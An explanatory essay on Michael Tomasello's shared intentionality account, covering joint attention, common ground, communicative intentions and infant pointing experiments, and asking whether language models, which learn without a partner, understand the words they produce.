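# Tomasello's shared intentionality account and whether language models understand what they produce

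## What the question is and the words it uses

Shared intentionality is the capacity and the wish to form goals, attention and knowledge jointly with others, as a "we". The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who developed the idea, regards it as the crucial difference between human minds and those of other animals. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) first set it out in full in *Understanding and sharing intentions*. On this account, infants learn to speak because they can attend to things together with other people and want to cooperate with them, and apes that were taught signs and symbols did not acquire language because they lack that capacity and that wish.

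Tomasello's account is now also applied to language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. These models produce fluent text on almost any subject, though no parent ever pointed things out to them. Whether they understand what they produce depends partly on whether Tomasello has explained how human children come to understand words or what understanding words is.

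A chimpanzee signs "more banana" to its keeper. A two-year-old says "doggie!" and looks round to make sure that her father has seen the dog. A language model, asked for a paragraph about dogs, writes one without mistakes. The model's paragraph contains far more information than the other two utterances, yet many people would credit the child with understanding and hesitate to credit the model. All three utterances can also be explained without assuming understanding. The chimpanzee may have learned that certain hand movements bring fruit, the child may be repeating a sound her parents make whenever a dog goes by, and the model may be recombining what people have written about dogs.

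Psychologists who study infants face the same choice between rich and lean interpretations. *A New Look at Infant Pointing* (Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, 2007) calls an interpretation rich if it credits infants with trying to influence what an adult knows, and lean if it credits them only with trying to make the adult do something. Several facts could favour a rich interpretation of a speaker's use of the word "dog": the speaker uses it correctly in new cases, can pick out dogs by it, or was trying to get something across to somebody. People also appeal to how the speaker learned the word. Much of the disagreement over language models is about whether this history matters if the model already has the relevant abilities.

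### Joint attention and common ground

Two individuals attend jointly to something when both attend to it and know that they are doing so together. For example, a girl watching a crane with her father glances from it to his face, and he smiles back. Two strangers who watch the same crane from opposite ends of the street are only looking at the same thing. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, say the difference depends on "knowing together". Tomasello and colleagues use this phrase to mean that both individuals know that they both know. They use "know" loosely, for attending or understanding, to avoid the philosophical debate about mutual knowledge.

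Other researchers use "joint attention" in a weaker sense. In *From joint attention to shared symbols*, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026) represent it as a constraint on simulated agents that both agents' private observations come from the same object. This links the agents' internal states, so that each carries information about the other, and a shared word can come to stand for part of that link. They state that their model does not explain how mutual awareness, shared goals or communicative intentions arise. A follower of Tomasello could therefore accept the model's results as evidence about the value of a common object and still deny that the agents attended to anything together.

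Common ground is what both people in an exchange know, and know that they both know. The psychologist Herbert Clark gave the term its present use, and Tomasello and colleagues illustrate it with an example. Two friends are walking and talking about the weather when one stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. With nothing else to go on, his friend cannot tell whether he means the bicycle, its colour or its seat, or why he wants her to look. Now suppose the bicycle has exactly the tyres she has been thinking of buying, but she has told nobody. She will not take him to be pointing at the tyres, since he cannot know she has been thinking of buying them. For her to read the gesture that way, both of them would have to know that he had found out about her interest in the tyres.

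Common ground also helps people work out why someone is communicating. If both friends know that she has lost her keys, he can point at them to tell her where they are. If both know that he is looking for the keys, he can use the same gesture to ask her to pass them. Strangers have common ground too, because members of a community can expect one another to know certain things. The most direct form of common ground is joint attention, when people perceive something together.

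### Communicative intentions, imperatives and declaratives

A communicative intention is a speaker's intention that the hearer recognise what the speaker is trying to get across. A guest who holds out an empty glass to her host has one. A guest who thinks it rude to ask may instead leave the glass where the host will notice it, hoping he will refill it without realising that she meant him to. Tomasello and colleagues take this case from the theorists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, and the underlying idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. The host learns that the glass is empty in both cases, but only the first guest has communicated with him in Grice's sense. The contrast matters for machines because a text can inform its reader even if nothing that produced it had a communicative intention.

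An imperative signal requests something, and a declarative signal informs a partner or shares an interest. The psychologists Elizabeth Bates, Luigia Camaioni and Virginia Volterra drew this distinction for infants in 1975. An infant might point imperatively at a glass to have it filled with water, or declaratively at the door their father is about to leave through. Both examples come from parents' observations of three infants aged 11 to 14 months. Tomasello divides declaratives into informing, which is a way of offering help, and sharing. Together with requesting, these are his three cooperative motives.

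The distinction matters because a lean explanation fits imperatives more easily. Camaioni held that an infant can make an imperative point while treating the adult merely as something that makes things happen, whereas a declarative point requires the infant to see that the adult has attention to direct. "More banana" is imperative and "doggie!" is declarative, so on Camaioni's view the child's word is better evidence of one mind addressing another. The psychologist Chris Moore and his colleagues proposed that even early declarative points serve only to get the adult to attend to the infant. Tomasello and Carpenter, by contrast, think that young children's requests also aim at what the other person knows and wants.

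### "Attention" inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 whose central operation also goes by the name of attention. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. From each vector the network computes three more, which engineers call a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and the product is high where query and key are similar. It then scales these scores, converts them into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in proportion to the weights. In symbols:

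Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, dₖ is the length of a key vector, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. In "the dog barked because it was hungry", the vector for "it" can take in information from the vector for "dog" this way.

Engineers took the name "attention" from psychology, but Lindsay (2020) notes in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* that their implementations do not always follow what scientists know about biological attention. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, call the term a misnomer for transformers that process images. In their experiments, these networks grouped parts of an image that looked alike. People notice a single odd item in a display almost at once, but the networks generally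 put more weight on the other items or on the background.

The operation called "attention" in a language model runs inside a single network, whereas joint attention takes two parties. A model's use of the operation is therefore not evidence that it can attend jointly with anyone, and proof that the operation is nothing like human attention would not show that the model can't.

### How developers make a language model

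In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. They then adjust its numerical values slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeat this over an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The recordings enter training partly as transcripts and captions. For images, a common method is to cut each picture into patches and convert every patch into a vector, so that a transformer can process patches much as it processes words. A model that takes both images and text is called a vision-language model.

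A pretrained network continues text but is not yet a dependable assistant, so developers train it further. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two outputs, and developers adjust the network to make outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) that it gave the model substantial training of this general kind after pretraining. It also pays crowd workers for tasks that include choosing between outputs. Rewards can also come from software, such as a program that checks whether code runs. OpenAI adds examples of office work that experienced professionals wrote and data that its older models generated.

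The models from both companies output only text, but that text can include commands. When developers connect a model to a browser or a computer, software carries out the commands and returns the results as new input, and this repeats until the task is done. A model in such a loop is an agent. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 did more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research with only high-level human input.

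### What it could mean that a model lacks joint attention

The claim that language models lack joint attention may be about training. During pretraining the network has no partner. The text includes conversations between people who were attending to things together, and OpenAI may also train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, but the network receives only records of these conversations. A caption pairs words with a picture, much as a father pairs "dog" with a dog, except that nobody checks where the learner is looking. The crowd workers come closer to being partners because they respond to the model's own output, but the network receives only their preference between two texts.

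The complaint may instead be about how models are used, since the user and the model share no scene in a chat. A user who types "he's at it again" while her dog digs up the lawn will have to explain what she means. How far this holds depends on the set-up. A photograph gives the user and the model the same picture, and an agent may be editing a document that the user has open on her screen. Even in a plain chat, both have access to the conversation so far, which could serve as common ground if the model can register what the user knows is in it.

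The claim may instead be that models have no capacity for joint attention at all. The facts about training or chats do not establish this. A child talking to her grandmother on the telephone shares no scene with her but still has the capacity. To find out whether a model has it, researchers need tests in which success depends on what a partner sees and knows.

### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding" needs the same treatment. In one sense, a speaker understands a word if she can use it correctly in inference. From "Rex is a dog" she concludes that Rex is an animal and was once a puppy, and she rejects "Rex is a dog and weighs nothing". Text is a good source for this ability because people write down so many of these connections. Kennington's *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) mentions evidence that language models learn what objects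 are for, mostly because people write about it.

Understanding a word can also mean that the word, as the speaker uses it, refers to something in the world. Kennington, a computer scientist, asks his students what "red" means. The question always stumps them, though they can easily pick out red things. He concludes that people learn such words by experiencing the things, and that a model trained only on text has no notion of their concrete meaning. He recalls asking ChatGPT, when it first came out, whether it had ever seen an apple, and it answered that it had never seen anything. That answer is weak evidence, since it is a product of training. The argument from experience is better, but another of his examples complicates it. Someone who has never seen a zebra may know only that it looks like a horse with black and white stripes. Kennington reasonably says that this person's understanding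 differs from that of someone who has seen one, but it is hard to deny that the person's word "zebra" refers to zebras. A defender of Kennington can reply that the person has at least seen horses and stripes. This reply has less force against models trained on a billion images, although Kennington counts images as only a small part of the experience that gives words their meaning.

Finally, a hearer may understand what a speaker means by her words on a particular occasion. A guest who says "it's getting late" usually means that she wants to go home, and a host who knows every word in the sentence can miss this. Tomasello writes mainly about this kind of understanding, and for him reference depends on it. The friend in the street can work out what the other person is pointing at only by considering what that person wants her to notice, given what they both know. Kennington distinguishes symbol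 grounding, which ties a word to things, from conversational grounding, in which two speakers make sure that they understand each other, for instance by asking for a repetition. One can support the other, as when someone points at a flower during a conversation and says that it is a dahlia.

Fluency alone does not establish all of these. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to accomplish things in the world. They draw partly on people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language but may still play chess, do arithmetic and manage complex social situations. If thought can survive the loss of language, they reason, good language does not prove good thought, nor does bad reasoning prove bad language. They judged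 the models of early 2024 to be near human level in formal competence and patchy in functional competence, but the distinction does not depend on that judgement.

### Acquisition conditions and possession conditions

An acquisition condition is something a learner needs in order to come to understand words. A possession condition is part of what understanding words consists in, however the learner acquired it. For example, suppose one girl learns chess from her grandfather, and another learns it from a book and has never met a second player. Both know how to play, so learning from another player is only one way to come to know chess. Knowing how a bishop moves is a possession condition, because a person who does not know it does not know chess, however she learned the game.

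Kennington writes that joint attention is necessary for the first words that children learn. This claim is about how human infants acquire language, and it leaves open what other learners need. He also asks whether it matters that language models learn differently from people. For example, people take in speech word by word, while a transformer can process the words of a passage in parallel. He writes that perhaps this does not matter, though one could argue that a model of language understanding must process language as humans do.

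If joint attention is only a condition on how children acquire language, the lack of a partner in pretraining is not evidence that language models don't understand, since they may be like the girl with the book. If understanding a word consists partly in being able to direct another person's attention with it, and in recognising when others do the same, then whether a model understands depends on its present capacities, whatever its history. One could also hold that no learner of any kind can reach understanding without joint attention. That is still a claim about how understanding is acquired, but it covers every possible learner, so studies of children alone could not establish it.

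Language models seem ideal for testing that last claim because they learned without a partner, but we would first have to decide whether they understand, using a standard that doesn't already include how understanding is acquired. In chess, everybody agrees on the rules, so a few games will show whether the girl with the book knows them. Philosophers and psychologists have no such agreement about what it means to understand a word.

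## Tomasello's account of how humans come to speak

Tomasello has argued for years against the common view that language is what makes humans unique. In Seddone and Tomasello's *Dialogo filosofico con il Prof. M. Tomasello* (2021), an interview, he says that language "doesn't come from nowhere" and builds on abilities that children have before they speak. In 2005, he and his colleagues wrote that saying only humans have language is like saying only humans build skyscrapers, when no other primate builds a free-standing shelter at all. On this view, we need to explain a more basic difference, which is what a one-year-old can do with other people before she learns to talk that an ape cannot.

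### Understanding what others want and see

Tomasello describes all intentional action as a loop, an idea he takes from control theory, where the stock example is a thermostat. A man who wants to open a box has a goal, acts on it, and watches the result to know whether to stop or try again. Someone who understands this loop can tell the man's failed attempt from a success, expects him to keep trying, and knows that he acts on what he can see.

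According to Tomasello, infants understand this much from about nine months, and great apes understand it too. Chimpanzees wait patiently when a person tries to give them food but keeps fumbling it, and lose patience when the person won't give it to them. Tomasello and Carpenter add that chimpanzees go after contested food only if a dominant animal can't see it. These skills are useful to an animal that competes with its neighbours. It can find food by following another's gaze, or get a person to fetch something, without caring whether the other knows or gains anything.

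### Doing things together

Two children have a joint goal of opening a box if each wants them to open it together and wants the other to want that too. It isn't enough for each to want the box open and know that the other does, because they may be racing to open it. Similarly, a girl who invites a friend to the cinema wants the friend to want to come, and not to come only because the friend's mother made her.

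Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, adapt three marks of a joint activity from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The partners commit to a joint goal, take different roles that they could swap, and are willing to help each other. Young children show this commitment when an adult stops playing with them and they try to bring him back into the game, whereas chimpanzees in the same situation mostly try to finish the task alone.

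Joint attention has a similar structure. Tomasello's example in the interview is a pen that he and Seddone are both looking at. They attend to it together, but each sees it from his own side, just as two people building something together each have their own job. He thinks children have to share attention to a thing before they can grasp that people see or describe the same thing differently.

Between about nine and twelve months, infants start to hold objects up for people to see, to point, and to copy what adults do with things. Tomasello and Carpenter explain the timing by two lines of development that meet at this age. One is the understanding of goals and perception, which apes also have and which probably evolved in competition. The other is a wish to share psychological states, which only humans have. Babies show this wish in the first months of life, when they and their parents take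 turns smiling and making sounds, but on this account a three-month-old does not yet understand goals and perception.

### The opaque bucket

Suppose an adult points to an opaque bucket in front of an infant. If she does this out of the blue, the infant cannot tell whether she means its colour, its material, its contents or something else, because the gesture is the same in each case. But if they are playing a game in which the infant has to find a hidden toy, Tomasello and Carpenter say that the infant will very likely conclude that the toy is in the bucket.

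To get there she has to follow the finger, take the gesture as meant for her, and work out why the adult wants her to look at the bucket. They both know that they are playing the game, that the toy is out of sight, and that the infant is the one looking for it. She also takes the adult to be helping. The only fact about the bucket that matters to the game is that it could hold a toy. So she can infer that the toy is in the bucket, although she can't see it and the adult is pointing only at the bucket.

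An infant who doesn't take the adult to be helping can follow the finger and still learn nothing. Tomasello and Carpenter think this is what happens to chimpanzees and other apes, which look where the person points and then choose a bucket at random. Apes choose the right bucket much more often if a person who has been competing with them strains to reach it. The reach looks like the pointing gesture, but to interpret it an ape only has to see what the person wants for himself.

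Tomasello and Moll then set the bucket example in a hardware store. If a friend points at the bucket while the two of you are looking for something to clean with, he means that you could use it for cleaning. If you have instead been looking for things made of a plastic you like, he means that the bucket is made of it. You can tell from common ground why the friend is pointing, as with the lost keys, but also whether he is presenting the bucket as a tool or as a sample of plastic.

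The example is strong evidence that the direction of a finger does not fix what the person pointing means. It is weaker evidence about what the infant is thinking, since an infant who had merely learned that people point at containers with things in them would also pick the right one. Pointing is also an extreme case, because a finger has no content of its own, whereas anyone who knows English will understand "the toy is in the bucket", even if they have only just walked in. Tomasello can reply that knowing English is itself common ground among its speakers, and that nobody could follow "it's in there" without more common ground. Still, a sentence can express much of what a pointing adult has to leave to the situation, so the example does not show that a reader needs as much common ground with a writer as the infant needs with the adult.

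### From gestures to words

Common ground explains how people can understand one another, but not why they communicate. Tomasello attributes this to three cooperative motives, which are requesting, informing and sharing. Apes that live with people learn to point at food they want, but according to Tomasello and Moll, nobody has ever seen an ape point just to share interest or to inform someone. In a review of Tomasello's *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), Kretzschmar (2011) explains that people who help others by informing them may later get help in return, even if not from the same people. Sharing feelings and attitudes enlarges the common ground that later communication draws on.

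In the 2008 book Tomasello argues that pointing and pantomime came before language, both in human evolution and in childhood. Neither needs a code agreed on beforehand. Forgács (2024), in *Meaning as mentalization*, notes that this reverses the order in Grice's theory. Grice's hearer first decodes the words and then works out what the speaker meant by them, assuming the speaker is cooperating, whereas Tomasello holds that people could work out what others meant before there were any words.

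Conventions then replace the gestures. Suppose some people mime digging when they want to go and look for roots. A newcomer who has never seen them dig can still learn that they all set off when someone makes this movement, and he can copy it. He has no reason to keep it looking like digging, so over time it may become an arbitrary sign. To learn such a sign, one has to copy other people closely. A young chimpanzee who sees her mother find insects under a log can learn that there are insects there and get at them in her own way. But Tomasello says nobody is clever enough to figure out the Italian word for "table" without hearing it from Italians. Arthur Jacobs, another reviewer of the 2008 book, lists imitation as the means of communication that children have and chimpanzees lack. He adds that people can keep to conventions because their thinking is recursive: each can think about what the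 others think.

Copying a word also differs from copying what someone does with a tool. A girl who copies her father's hammering takes his place and does to the nail what he did. But when he says "dog" to her, he is directing the word at her. If she only took his place, she would say "dog" to herself. To learn the word, she also has to put him in her place and say it to him to draw his attention to a dog. This role reversal gives her a symbol that she understands as both speaker and hearer. In 2005, Tomasello and colleagues doubted that chimpanzees understand that a gesture they make is the same as one they receive.

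Grammar comes last in Tomasello's account. The page on *Origins of Human Communication* from CARTA, an academic centre for the study of human origins, describes how each motive for communicating shaped grammar differently. People need little grammar to ask for help with something in front of them, more to inform someone about absent people and past events, and still more to tell a long story. In Tomasello's view, conversation remains cooperative because the speaker adjusts her words to the hearer, and the hearer nods or asks her to repeat herself.

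### How the theory changed

In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), Tomasello distinguished humans from apes differently, holding that only humans understand others as beings with intentions like their own. A child can learn words, he argued, because she sees that a speaker is trying to direct her attention. He thought that infants come to understand others this way by analogy with themselves. At about eight months they begin to separate means from ends in their own actions, and soon afterwards they attribute goals to other people.

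Experiments with chimpanzees then contradicted Tomasello's 1999 theory. By 2003 he and his colleagues accepted that apes understand something of what others see and are trying to do. In 2005 they proposed that sharing intentions, rather than understanding them, sets humans apart. Sharing them takes a motive as well as a skill. They also gave up the idea that infants need only identify with other people's bodies to understand their minds, since newborn chimpanzees copy faces too. A program that was good at predicting what people want would have had the decisive ability under the 1999 theory, but under the 2005 theory it could have that ability and still, like chimpanzees, not share intentions.

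In *Becoming Human* (2019), Tomasello put more weight on a later stage. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, explain that he now describes two revolutions. At nine months the infant becomes able to form a "we" with a particular partner, which he calls joint intentionality. At about three years the child acquires collective intentionality, which means that she thinks as a member of a group and treats its ways of doing things as the right ways. In an experiment that Tomasello and Carpenter report, many children of two and three protested when a puppet got a newly taught activity wrong. On his view these steps repeat the course of evolution, in which early humans first collaborated in pairs or small parties and later, by about 150,000 years ago, formed cultural groups.

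The 2019 book also explains more clearly where these abilities come from. Joint attention matures at a certain age, so no amount of practice will produce it in a six-month-old, but it also depends on ordinary interaction with other people. Moll, Nichols and Mackey compare it to the eye muscles, which waste away without use. The theory is therefore about how one species develops, and it gives no reason to expect the same timetable in a learner that is not a human child.

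They also mention the criticism that researchers in this line of work keep "raising the bar" by calling some higher ability uniquely human each time apes turn out to have a lower one. It is reasonable to change a theory in the light of evidence. But Tomasello settled on shared intentionality partly because apes still seemed to lack it, so the apes' failures that led him to it cannot also count as tests of it, though experiments designed afterwards can.

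Moll, Nichols and Mackey question the stage at three years, because a three-year-old may believe that there is a right way to do something without thinking of it as her group's way. They imagine a child whose relative uses some words from another language at home. She learns that these words belong to a particular set of speakers only when she uses them at school and nobody understands her. They also cite a bead-threading race in which children under four or five did not realise that they could win by taking beads their rival needed, so it is doubtful that children this young think in terms of "us" against "them". If this is right, a child can understand what a dog is called without any idea of the community that calls it that.

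### Sharing in the first months of life

The psychiatrist Daniel Stern recorded a three-month-old boy who was nursing when his mother turned to look at him. He stopped sucking, looked back at her, and let go of the nipple as he began to smile. She greeted him over and over in a rising voice, and he grew more excited. When the excitement faded, he revived it with a jerk of his head and a bigger smile. The psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen calls this kind of exchange primary intersubjectivity. He and others take it to show that infants share experiences with people long before nine months. *Sharing Experiences in Infancy* (Moll, Pueschel and colleagues, 2021) compares this view with Tomasello's and looks for a position between them.

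Vasudevi Reddy, a psychologist, goes further than Trevarthen. She argues that the two-month-old already feels her mother attending to her, so the exchange has the three-part structure of joint attention, with the baby herself as the object. Tomasello grants that such exchanges let parent and child share emotion and help them bond, but he does not count them as intersubjective, because the baby does not yet understand other people as having experiences. He also denies that they involve joint attention, because the parent and baby have no topic.

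Moll and colleagues side with Tomasello. They find no convincing evidence that a two-month-old thinks about how she looks to her mother. They also point to children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, who are unusually sociable and keen on eye contact but have trouble with joint attention to objects. Their language develops late and atypically. Joint attention at age one predicts later language. Nobody has shown this for the early face-to-face exchanges, though Moll and colleagues admit that few studies have looked.

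They agree with Trevarthen that the early exchanges involve real sharing. They note that researchers look for shared glances and smiles to tell whether an infant is attending jointly with an adult, and that two-month-olds use these same signals. They also cite studies in which some infants of five to seven months already looked to their partners in this way, which suggests gradual growth rather than a revolution. Joint attention to objects can still be part of the explanation of how children learn words, but the sharing in it may begin earlier and be simpler than Tomasello thinks, and may not depend on reasoning about other minds.

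### How much mind-reading joint attention takes

This last point bears on the weakest part of the theory, the claim that joint attention is recursive. In the case of a book, Tomasello attends to the book and to Seddone's attention to it, Seddone attends to Tomasello's attention, Tomasello attends to that, and so on. He says that he has no explanation for this and that nobody really knows how to describe it. Forgács adds that Tomasello credits nine-month-olds with recursive mind-reading, yet holds that children under four have only a rudimentary grasp of other people's minds, much like that of apes. Forgács finds it unclear how sophisticated an infant's representations need to be to support joint attention.

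Planer (2023), in *Cooperative Breeding and the Evolutionary Origins of Shared Intentionality*, suggests a more modest requirement. Each partner may need to think about the other's thinking about his own thinking, but need not go further. This seems enough for the bucket example, where the infant must see that the adult wants her to notice something but need not consider what the adult thinks about her seeing this.

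The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra offer a theory that tries to do without mind-reading. As Forgács describes it, adults mark their teaching with signals, such as eye contact and the high, sing-song speech people use with babies, which infants can recognise at about four or five months, perhaps innately. Tomasello and colleagues replied in 2005 that teaching of this kind already relies on shared intentionality. That seems right for the bucket, because an infant can learn from eye contact that the pointing gesture is meant for her, but not whether it concerns the bucket's colour or its contents. It is less clear that this common ground has to be recursive, since the infant might only need to keep track of what she and the adult had been doing.

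### The disputed evolutionary story

Tomasello originally argued that humans evolved these abilities because they came to depend on foraging together. People who hunt large animals have to plan, divide the work, help a partner in trouble, and share the meat in a way that keeps everyone willing to hunt again. But infants show the first signs of shared intentionality many years before they can forage, so in 2017 Tomasello and Iván González-Cabrera added a second evolutionary pressure. Humans are cooperative breeders, meaning that adults other than the parents help raise the young. Infants who could share feelings and attention would have attracted more care, and the same abilities would have helped them forage later.

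Planer, a philosopher, sees two problems with this. Tomasello and González-Cabrera explain joint attention as a human wish to share emotions combined with an understanding of intentions that all great apes have. But joint attention requires at least thinking about another's thinking about oneself, and there is little or no evidence that apes can do this. In the interview Tomasello himself says that a chimpanzee can think "he sees the monkey" but not "he sees me seeing the monkey". Combining the wish with the understanding therefore doesn't explain joint attention. Planer also doubts that the model accounts for how adults respond. An infant's attempts to share attention would bring her more care only if adults recognised them, enjoyed them and looked after her better as a result.

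He proposes the reverse order, in which adults evolved shared intentionality for foraging before cooperative breeding favoured infants who developed it earlier. His version avoids the first problem because it does not require joint attention to have developed from abilities apes already had.

The linguist Derek Bickerton objected in 2005 that language may have come before shared intentionality. He thought our ancestors could have understood single words with little more grasp of intentions than apes have today, and that language and shared intentionality then helped each other develop. Tomasello and colleagues asked in reply why apes do not now use single words with one another, or even point things out to one another. The challenge is fair but not decisive, since apes may lack something else that words require. The evidence that infants learn words through joint attention comes from living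 children, so that part of the account could hold even if the story about hunting is wrong.

### Five criteria

The five criteria below are a reconstruction from Tomasello's texts, because he gives no checklist for deciding whether a creature understands words. Perhaps the closest thing to one is a lecture outline on his work at Canal-U, a French video library for universities. It lists joint attention, communicative intention and the cooperative motive to share information as what apes lack. The last column is an interpretation, because Tomasello doesn't distinguish the conditions for acquiring an understanding of words from the conditions for having it.

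| Criterion | Definition | Behaviour that would show it | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint attention | Two individuals attend to the same thing and both know that they are doing so together | Looks from the object to the partner's face and back, and tries again if the partner doesn't respond to the object with her | Acquisition |
| Common ground | What the parties know, and know that they both know | Takes the same gesture or words differently from a partner who shared an earlier activity and from one who did not | Possession |
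| Communicative intention | A speaker's intention that the hearer recognise what the speaker is trying to get across | Makes sure that the partner notices the signal, changes it if he misunderstands, and treats others' signals as meant for her | Possession |
| Cooperative motives | Requesting, informing and sharing | Tells a partner something that only he needs, or shows him something without wanting it | Mainly acquisition |
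| Role reversal | Learning a symbol by seeing that one can direct it at others as they directed it at oneself | Uses a new sign towards the person who first used it towards her, and expects him to understand it | Acquisition |

Joint attention is the clearest condition for acquiring language. Tomasello says in the interview that it "sets the stage for language acquisition", and that children can communicate complex messages by pointing before they have language. He also says that all discourse consists of two people talking about some third thing, which suggests that joint attention to a topic is part of using language too. But people can also talk about things that neither can see, and for that they need something closer to common ground.

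Common ground is a possession condition because Tomasello ties it to using language as well as learning it. He says people can't really use language unless they share some background knowledge. Common ground also helps children learn words, but an adult who had lost all common ground with others could no longer tell what they meant, however she had learned to speak. It doesn't matter how she acquired the common ground.

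The claims about communicative intentions are stronger still. Tomasello and Moll analyse such an intention as containing a second one, because the speaker intends the hearer to know that she intends something for him. They write that without cooperative communication of this sort human language is "not even thinkable". Tomasello and colleagues had already written that the idea of linguistic communication without skills of reading and sharing intentions is incoherent. These are claims about what language is, so experiments with infants cannot establish them.

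Tomasello's texts are mixed on whether cooperative motives are an acquisition condition or a possession condition. He uses the motives to explain why human children start to communicate as they do, which makes them an acquisition condition. He does not require them in every act of speech. In 2005 he and his colleagues accepted that a liar, who speaks for selfish reasons, still communicates, provided that she and the hearer cooperate in getting the message across. The hearer does have to recognise that someone might be trying to help him. Otherwise, like the apes, he will notice the bucket being pointed at without working out why. That recognition is closer to a possession condition, but it belongs with understanding communicative intentions rather than with cooperative motives.

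Role reversal is an acquisition condition by definition, because it is a way of learning. Through it, a child comes to understand a symbol as both speaker and hearer, and Tomasello treats this two-sided understanding as part of what a symbol is. A learner who gained this understanding in another way would not meet the role reversal criterion, but would have everything that role reversal gives a child.

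## Experiments with infants and young children

Infants can extend an index finger at three months, but nobody has found that they use it to communicate then. They start pointing things out to other people at 11 or 12 months, and start learning words in earnest only a couple of months later. If pointing already takes some grasp of other people's attention, then children have that grasp before language and could build language on it. Tomasello and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig therefore tried to find out what infants want when they point.

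### Pointing to share interest

In *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest* (2004), Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues tested Moore's proposal that infants point only to get attention for themselves. They varied how an adult reacted when an infant pointed. They sat 75 infants, about 12 months old, in front of a screen with curtained windows. On each of ten trials, a curtain opened and a puppet danced or a string of lights flashed, silently and out of reach. An adult next to the infant ignored the display until the infant pointed, then reacted for ten seconds. Each infant saw the same type of reaction on every trial. With some infants, she looked back and forth between the display and the infant and talked excitedly about the display. With others, she talked just as excitedly about the infant and never looked at the display. With the rest, she either looked at the display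 in silence or picked at her fingernails.

When the adult shared their interest, infants pointed on more trials than in any other group, and fewer times within each trial. Infants kept pointing at the puppet when the adult gave them full attention but did not react to it, which is hard to explain if attention was all they wanted.

Some of these measures partly depend on each other. Infants whose interest the adult shared tended to hold each point longer, which left them less of the ten seconds to point again. On the first trial only 12 of the 75 infants pointed more than once, and the groups did not reliably differ in this, so the infants may have needed several trials to learn what to expect of this adult. The results also allow a lean interpretation, in which an infant has learned that adults usually look at what she points to and exclaim over it, and tries again when they don't, without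 any idea that adults have attention to direct.

Tomasello and colleagues report further experiments that make the lean interpretation harder to maintain. When the adult responded with delight to the wrong object nearby, 12-month-olds pointed again at the one they had meant. When she looked at the right object but seemed bored by it, they did not insist, and they pointed less for her on later trials. Infants of this age also pointed to the place where something interesting had been but no longer was, especially if the adult had not seen it. A learned expectation could still explain each of these findings, but it would have to include which object the adult reacts to, how she feels about it and what she has missed, which is close to what the rich interpretation says infants understand.

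### Pointing to inform

An infant who points to share her excitement also benefits from pointing, so Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2006), in *12- and 18-Month-Olds Point to Provide Information for Others*, looked for points that help only the other person. In their first experiment, an adult used a pen or a hairclip, or played with a toy together with the infant, then dropped the object as if by accident and looked around for it. The infants, 25 aged 12 months and 28 aged 18 months, pointed to the object on 58 per cent of trials. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis counted a point as a request if the infant also reached, whined or leaned towards the object. Only 5 per cent of the points met this criterion.

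But the infants may have pointed because falling things are interesting, or because the adult soon asked where the object was and named it, as in a familiar naming game. The second experiment, with 16 new infants of each age, dealt with both problems. The adult used one of two objects, for example a hole-puncher to file some paper. Both objects then went missing in the same way, and she returned to her task and searched for about 15 seconds before asking anything. The 12-month-olds pointed to the object she needed on 24 per cent of trials and to the other on 9 per cent. At 18 months the figures were 35 and 10 per cent. Four out of five points came before the adult asked a question, and infants rarely went on gesturing once she had the object back.

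The object the adult needed was also the one she had just picked up, named and used, so infants may have pointed to it simply because it was on their minds. In a later experiment that Tomasello and colleagues describe, the adult had put one object aside herself, while the other had fallen without her noticing. Infants pointed more often to the one that had fallen. This requires keeping track of what she had seen, which chimpanzees can also do, but the infants used it to tell her something from which they gained nothing. Even the 18-month-olds pointed on fewer than half of the trials in the second experiment, which is a reason for caution about how strong the infants' wish to inform her was.

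### Understanding a point through what one has shared

Tomasello's example of the opaque bucket comes from an experiment in which 14-month-old infants found a hidden toy when an adult pointed to the correct one of two buckets. To check that the infants were not just following a learned rule about fingers and containers, the experimenters added a condition in which the adult's finger stuck out towards the correct bucket while she examined her own wrist. In this condition, the infants failed to find the toy, so the shape and direction of the hand were not enough. Behne, Liszkowski and colleagues (2012), in *Twelve-month-olds' comprehension and production of pointing*, found that most infants could already do the task at 12 months, and that many then reversed roles by pointing for the adult, before they had to do so with words.

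Finding the toy doesn't show that infants rely on common ground, because an infant already looking for a toy might search wherever somebody draws her attention. In *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*, Liebal, Behne and colleagues (2009) separated what the infant was doing from what she had shared with the person pointing. Each infant first did a puzzle with one adult, who could not find the last piece and left the room. The infant then tidied toys into a basket with another adult. Behind them lay an orange cardboard triangle that could be either the missing piece or one more toy to tidy away. The puzzle partner came back, and one of the two adults pointed to the triangle and said "Oh, there!"

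Most of the 24 infants aged 18 months put the triangle into the puzzle when the puzzle partner pointed, and into the basket when the tidying partner pointed. The puzzle result matters more because those infants had to stop what they had just been doing. The 24 infants aged 14 months used the triangle the same way regardless of who pointed.

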